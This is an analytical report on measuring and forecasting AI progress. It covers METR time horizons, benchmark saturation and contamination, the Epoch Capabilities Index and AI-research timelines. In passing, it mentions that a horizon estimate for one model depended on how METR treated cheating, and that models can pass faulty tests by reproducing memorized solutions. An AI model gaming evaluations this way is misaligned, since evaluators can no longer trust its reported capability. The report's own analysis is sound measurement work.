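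### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks are easier than real work. A program can score every task, none involves other people or agents, few penalize a single mistake, and little changes while the model is working. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

In reply, METR cites an experiment in which it rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the surroundings change. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This is useful evidence against the idea that progress is confined to the tidiest problems, but it can't settle the matter because even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring.

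The November update adds tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't easily check whether a research question was well chosen. Models may therefore remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment even as their horizons on checkable tasks keep growing.

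On OpenAI's own work, the trend looks much like METR's, though the time horizons are far shorter. OpenAI reported in November that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each group at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of about five months.

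The same calculation gives 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth. A curve through two points is very crude, and 16 minutes is well outside the range of the tasks that produced it. But this slow growth helps explain a more dramatic claim. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work at an 80% success rate with figures extrapolated from METR's chart, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the real-work ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also thinks the gap is widening. His comparison uses estimates that others converted from a general index of capability, not horizons that METR measured, and it uses the success rate at which OpenAI's progress looks slowest. The factor of 33 is therefore shaky, though a large gap between benchmark tasks and real ones seems well supported.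 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Success rates vary with the kind of work, even inside one laboratory. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single time horizon for "AI research" would average over that difference.

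### Is half the time good enough?

After METR published its figure for Mythos Preview, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. He asks for results at 95% or 99%.

METR uses 50% partly because it can measure horizons best at that success rate. Near 100%, one faulty task or misread instruction can completely change the estimate, and Kwa and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to measure horizons at very high success rates. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The second figure is an artefact of extrapolating the curve too far, since METR's tasks of that length are things like choosing a filename.

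METR also publishes 80% horizons, which in its first study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. This is reasonable evidence that models weren't only getting better at succeeding occasionally. But the two horizons don't grow at the same rate between every pair of models. On the original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long, at 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Anyone who needed a dependable assistant would have noticed much less progress between those two models than METR's chart of 50% horizons suggests.

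The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes an engineer five hours, and a model succeeds at it half the time. If checking the model's work takes 15 minutes, an engineer who tries the model first will spend 2.75 hours on average, because they always do the check and half the time must also do the task themselves. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. In METR's test on its own software, maintainers needed an average of three and a half minutes to judge a submission. A research plan can take months to prove wrong, so a model that is right half the time may be of little use for that kind of work.

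## Comparing models across changing benchmarks

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks to its suite because the best models kept reaching the limit of what it could measure. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so none covers the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Some also leak into training data or contain faulty questions. Anyone who wants a long record of progress therefore has to link results from several benchmarks, and the record's accuracy depends on how well they are linked.

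### How three benchmarks wore out

ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles in the ARC series, appeared in March 2025. GPT-5 scored about 10% on it in August, and GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% in October. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, but that score isn't directly comparable because entries had to run on a small computing budget. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A month later ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, having found signs that models had been trained on data from the earlier versions.

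Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the whole FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

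The correction complicates the comparison between 5% and 97.6%. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so fixing the answer can raise scores without any change in the models. But such fixes can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have meant only about 9% on the remaining problems.

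OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair or unclear. The new version has 500 programming problems from real software projects, all checked by people. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them at launch, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

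Those percentages imply about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A higher score could partly reflect luck or memorization, since a model that has seen the official solution can pass a faulty test by reproducing it. The benchmark can still separate a model that scores 30% from one that scores 60%, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models writes better code.

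### Putting models and tests on one scale

A *latent scale* is a scale of ability that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from results on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one for AI models. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ on the same scale, and predicts the model's score with a logistic function:

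$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $a$ depends on the benchmark and controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. With $a = 1$, the formula gives these scores for two models on two benchmarks:

| Model's capability | Benchmark of difficulty 0 | Benchmark of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 2$ | 88% | 12% |
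| $C = 4$ | 98% | 50% |

The models are two units apart in both columns, but the gap is 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark might conclude the models were nearly equal. For the same reason, a rise in the best score from 88% to 98% in one year may reflect as much progress as a rise from 12% to 50% in another.

A steep slope makes a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the weaker model would score about 2%, the stronger one would still score 50%, and a model at $C = 6$ would score 98%. With a slope of 0.5, the three scores would be 27%, 50% and 73%. The steep benchmark separates similar models better but saturates sooner, because its questions range less widely in difficulty.

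The formula comes from item response theory. In the theory's common two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly depends on the test-taker's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question distinguishes stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs this kind of measurement theory because an average score doesn't explain why a model succeeds or fails.

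EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organization, uses a simpler version for part of its language test, in which every question has the same slope. It estimated the abilities of 16,240 candidates but left out anyone who got every question right or every question wrong. A perfect score is consistent with any ability above a certain level, so it can't show how far above that level the candidate is. The same problem arises when a model scores 100% on a benchmark.

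Standard item response models use the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a whole benchmark. This lets them include many benchmarks that publish only averages. It also makes the fit more sensitive to arbitrary choices. For example, if a benchmark's organizers split it into two similar halves and published both scores, it would count about twice as much in the fit, even though no model had answered any new questions.

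### Why some models have to take both tests

Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 88%, while model B was tested only on a hard one and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and B's ability equals the hard one's difficulty. These scores can't show which model is better, because nobody knows how much harder the second benchmark is.

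The missing distance can be calculated from the scores of a model that has taken both benchmarks. If it scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, its ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four units harder, which puts B two units above A. *Linking* means using overlaps like this to place results from different tests on a common scale.

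A link works best when the shared models get middling scores on both tests. An error of one percentage point moves a model by only 0.04 units on this scale when its score is near 50%, but by 0.7 units between 98% and 99%. A few wrong entries in an answer key can therefore distort the position of a very strong model, and one lucky answer can do the same for a weak model on a very hard test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then used least squares to find the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best matched the scores. The estimated rate of progress didn't depend on just one or two benchmarks. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random benchmarks removed, it mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units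 a year, with a median of 0.54.

Ho and colleagues' difficulty estimates are less reliable for new benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, all the results lie on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think their method then tends to overestimate the difficulty. A new benchmark can therefore look much harder than it is until some model does fairly well on it.

### The zero and the unit

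Adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1.60.

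For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers work like temperatures in Celsius, where 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, so GPT-5's 20-point lead doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because it fits all the models and benchmarks together. In two of its published tables, which use somewhat different data, o1 has scores of 142.3 and 142.7. The score for Meta's Llama 3-70B rose more, from 119.1 to 122.6, although the model hadn't changed. A difference between scores from two editions of the index may therefore reflect a revision rather than progress.

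It is harder to tell whether ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. Results from Ho and colleagues give the objection some support. When they replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well. The scores alone therefore don't determine the shape of the curve, and a different shape can stretch some parts of the scale.

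In a fit that includes older data, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units on the scale and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable. They also warn that estimates for the oldest models rest on sparse data.

Comparing the points with time horizons helps give them a practical meaning. Ho and colleagues took the models that also had METR horizons, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But newer models usually do better on both measures, so the two would probably correlate strongly even if they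 depended on partly different skills.

### Faster growth after April 2024

With a long record, researchers can test whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they were released. It then compared how well a single straight line and two lines that meet at a breakpoint fit those scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break.

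The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the models on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The two-line model did better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% of the time on the other.

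The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The analysis used only seventeen points and didn't test whether growth had been accelerating smoothly all along.

Ho and colleagues found almost the same break with their own fit, a change from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so a detection from it alone would be weak evidence.

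Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a better test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

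The first three measures showed strong evidence of faster growth. Separate lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

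WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, and companies may not have focused on these conditions in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the evidence for a speed-up is good in those areas but thin elsewhere.

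The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is also weaker support than it seems. The forum post on the *y*-axis points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. For example, if tests introduced after 2024 mostly covered skills that reasoning models had just gained, both trends would steepen even if other skills hadn't improved any faster.

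Epoch AI has since reported that the top score rose steadily, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. These are some of the leading models in its table, with two others that fix the scale:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
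| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. The gain works out to about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend. The figures look more like a shift to a faster steady rate than continued acceleration.

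Small differences near the top of the index mean little. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, and their intervals overlap almost completely with each other and with Fable 5's, so the index can't show which of the three is best.

Larger gaps are more informative, and dividing a gap by the trend's rate of improvement converts it into time. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3. The best models passed that score around March, so Kimi K3 was roughly four months behind. However, Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger.

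### What a single number hides

One number can represent a model well only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else, which is often true. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted scale accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The exceptions are useful to anyone choosing a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its prediction. On GeoBench, where a model has to identify the country in an image, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

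Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

When models have different strengths, their ranking on a single index can depend on which benchmarks it includes. Suppose one model has a capability of 4 in coding and 2 in vision, and another has 2 in coding and 4 in vision. An index built from eight coding benchmarks and two vision benchmarks will rank the coding model higher, while an index built from two coding benchmarks and eight vision benchmarks will rank the vision model higher. Both rankings are correct for their mix of benchmarks, but they don't show which model is better at a specific task such as reading X-rays.

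Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a score of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI scales every domain to the same level as the general index, so the domain scores show which models are relatively strong at mathematics, but not whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at programming.

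Adding people to the scale makes it even harder to assign each benchmark a single difficulty. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no one value can be right for both. To address this, the forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This better describes test-takers whose abilities are uneven, but it requires more results from each one, and many models have taken only a handful of tests.

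Companies can also distort the scale by training models for particular tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that large AI companies had reported with ones they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that big. The result is mildly reassuring but can't rule out the problem, because the test used only 19 benchmarks and would miss any training that raised scores on both groups equally.

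### When the links are weak

Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, which summarizes Anthropic's model card, few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones. Anthropic's numbers are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's, although both use the same method. Globaia reports that the benchmark trend in METR's November assessment of Anthropic uses Anthropic's version of the index. Outsiders can't recalculate that trend without the internal results.

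Costa audited the public data on 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed (available only through their developers) and 35 with open weights. He had hoped to forecast capability from the computing power used in training, which requires data on both for the same systems. He found estimates of training compute for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both.

Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't fill the gap. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a horizon. All 26 horizons belong to closed systems, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A line fitted to the seven systems with both figures would mostly describe older closed models whose compute outsiders could estimate. Costa objects to treating the missing figures as random,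 because whether a figure is missing depends on what companies disclose.

Costa also tested how horizons on METR's original tasks relate to those on Time Horizon 1.1, using seven systems measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, he estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would be 1 if the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a model whose horizon was eight times as long as another's on the old tasks would have one about 12 times as long on the new ones.

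This directly affects estimates of progress. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks. Dividing that by 1.206 gives about 90 days, close to the 89 that METR reported with the new tasks. The match suggests that the choice of tasks can account for the difference in doubling times, without the models having improved any faster, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two calculations share much of their data.

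Whether a new test seems to spread models further apart can depend on how analysts express the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31, which suggests that MMLU-Pro spreads models further apart. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the slope was 0.98, about what would be expected if MMLU-Pro were just harder by a fixed amount.

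A harder test can widen the gap between two models' scores even if the distance between them on the underlying scale stays the same. For example, if two models score 80% and 90% on an old test, they would score about 60% and 77% on a new test that is one logistic unit harder, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 17. The logistic scale suits scores that must fall between 0% and 100%, but it may not be the right one. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

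Samples this small can miss important changes. Costa calculates that both comparisons would reliably detect a slope's difference from 1 only if it were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared systems. He recommends choosing a set of models with a wide range of ability in advance and running them on both the old and new versions of a benchmark. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

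Costa's third finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73.2%, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. If METR's tasks have a shared flaw, it may affect all 52 results, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements.

That percentage needs some caution. Costa chose many of the systems to compare compute with time horizons, so METR was bound to feature heavily. His record also has a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, or 52 figures in total. If those are the 52 results, he counted two readings from each model's curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still high.

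The audit is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and he says his sample is selected, not a census. Its percentages describe his record and shouldn't be applied to AI evaluation as a whole. The finding about missing data is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on a statistical model and other researchers can check it system by system.

### Fixed budgets and item-level results

Many of these difficulties come from combining results that different people obtained in different ways. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, avoids some of them by controlling the test conditions. According to Costa, CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, combined item response modelling with fixed agent software, fixed token budgets, held-out tasks and cost measurements.

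Using the same software and budget for every model makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. Held-out tasks reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. Results for individual questions, unlike an average score, let evaluators notice when weak models pass a question that strong models fail, which is often a sign of a faulty answer key.

Item response models can be less reliable for AI systems than for people. A language test may have thousands of candidates who learned separately, while an AI evaluation may have a few dozen models, many of them closely related and from the same company. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the estimated question difficulties and model rankings unstable.

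A fixed budget can also favour some models over others. Suppose one model scores 50% with a small token budget and 55% with four times as much, while another goes from 40% to 65%. The first model scores higher with the small budget, but the second scores higher with the large one. Costa therefore recommends publishing how scores change with the budget. A company that runs millions of cheap queries could then compare models at small budgets, and an agency worried about a well-funded attacker could compare them at large ones.

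## Using tracked trends to make dated forecasts

To forecast when AI will reach a milestone, people usually choose a measure that has been rising steadily and calculate when it will reach a certain level. Costa notes that a dated forecast needs three things besides the scores: a defined target, a variable along which to measure progress, and a rule for deciding when a system has reached the target. The arithmetic is then easy, but the date depends on four premises:

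1. The indicator measures what matters.
2. The trend will continue.
3. The forecaster knows what level of the indicator counts as the target.
4. Nothing else holds the target back.

A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴). If one fails, the milestone may come earlier or later than forecast.

### From 16 hours to a working month

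Suppose the target is a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. If 16 hours is the exact value, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

At 89 days per doubling, METR's estimate for models since 2024, this takes about 10 months and ends in January 2027. At four months per doubling, the rate Anthropic gave in June, it takes 13.5 months and ends around late April 2027. At 196 days, METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, it takes 22 months and ends in January 2028, a year later than at the 89-day rate.

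The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings wide, almost as large as the whole distance to the target. These are the waiting times from March 2026, in months:

| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 months | 17.2 | 13.5 | 6.4 |
| 196 days | 27.7 | 21.8 | 10.3 |

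The dates run from August 2026 to July 2028. The earliest has passed, and it's hard to tell whether it was wrong. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June already exceeded a working month, but that estimate depended on how METR treated cheating.

### How far the premises hold

Time horizons are a reasonable indicator of how much AI could speed up AI research, because much of that research is software work and a system that can finish month-long projects could take over a good part of it. But a system's horizon varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, they are a half to a third as long as on METR's. Mythos Preview would therefore have a horizon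 of 320 hours on the easily checked tasks, well past the target. On ordinary company work, it would reach the target four to six months later than on METR's tasks, assuming horizons double every four months.

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, while Redwood Research, which puts the gap at a factor of two or three, doesn't see it growing rapidly. A constant gap delays a milestone by a fixed number of months, but a widening gap slows the trend on real work. For example, if benchmark horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the gap doubles over the same year, horizons on real work grow only fourfold, so they double every six months.

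The best evidence that the trend will continue is the growth of the resources behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Performance has also improved predictably with computing power over several orders of magnitude. However, forecasters can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extrapolating. One estimate in the review is that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether AI-generated text can fully replace it.

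A working month is easy to define and long enough to include most stages of a software project, but it is much harder to know what a system with that horizon could do for a company. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says it doesn't know what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. In METR's first study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so requiring 80% success would add 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 10 months if each doubling takes four months.

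The case for ignoring outside obstacles is strongest for forecasts of the first system with some ability, because a laboratory can build one before any customer uses it. For forecasts of economic change, Sarma and colleagues give good reasons to expect delays. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity.

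Deliberate slowdowns can delay even the first system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This makes its forecasts clearer but harder to test, because a missed date could mean that the forecast was wrong or that somebody slowed down.

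### Three ways to forecast an automated coder

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project's forecasting model first estimates when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

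The project originally relied on time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other anchors, revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now $U_0$, an Automated Coder needs $U^*$, and uplift minus 1 doubles every $D$ months, the waiting time is

$$T = D \,\log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

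Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give $5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21$ months, or roughly May 2028.

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months. The present uplift matters much more. The wait falls to 13 months if the present uplift is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and is 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound. Forecasts based on uplift therefore have an advantage over those based on time horizons, because researchers can at least try to measure the present uplift, while no experiment today can show what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

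Forecasters often measure uplift by asking people how much AI tools speed up their work. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but the trial is still a strong reason to distrust self-reports. The estimated growth in uplift also compares the median answer from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool with a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from the change in sample and method. The surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five, partly in deference to other researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

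For the revenue anchor, the project relates the leading company's annualized revenue to the ECI and guesses what revenue an Automated Coder would bring. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. Revenue is easier to measure than ability, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The project admits it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

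### The November revision

The project changed its forecast sharply three months later, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it.

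Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. Progress was 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase to the old rate gives 1.72. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

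All of them now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they call *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), before 2028.

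They used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports for its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
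| Keep only runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

These forecasts look more consistent than the evidence behind them. Several rest on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would affect more than one row. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3, which METR also considers plausible, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at 1.24 instead of 1.72.

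According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

Much of the acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling this.

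METR's finding justifies an earlier forecast because it was surprising and based on unusually good access, but it is weaker support for treating 2027 as the likely date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn their main conclusions.

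### Different targets or different speeds?

Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

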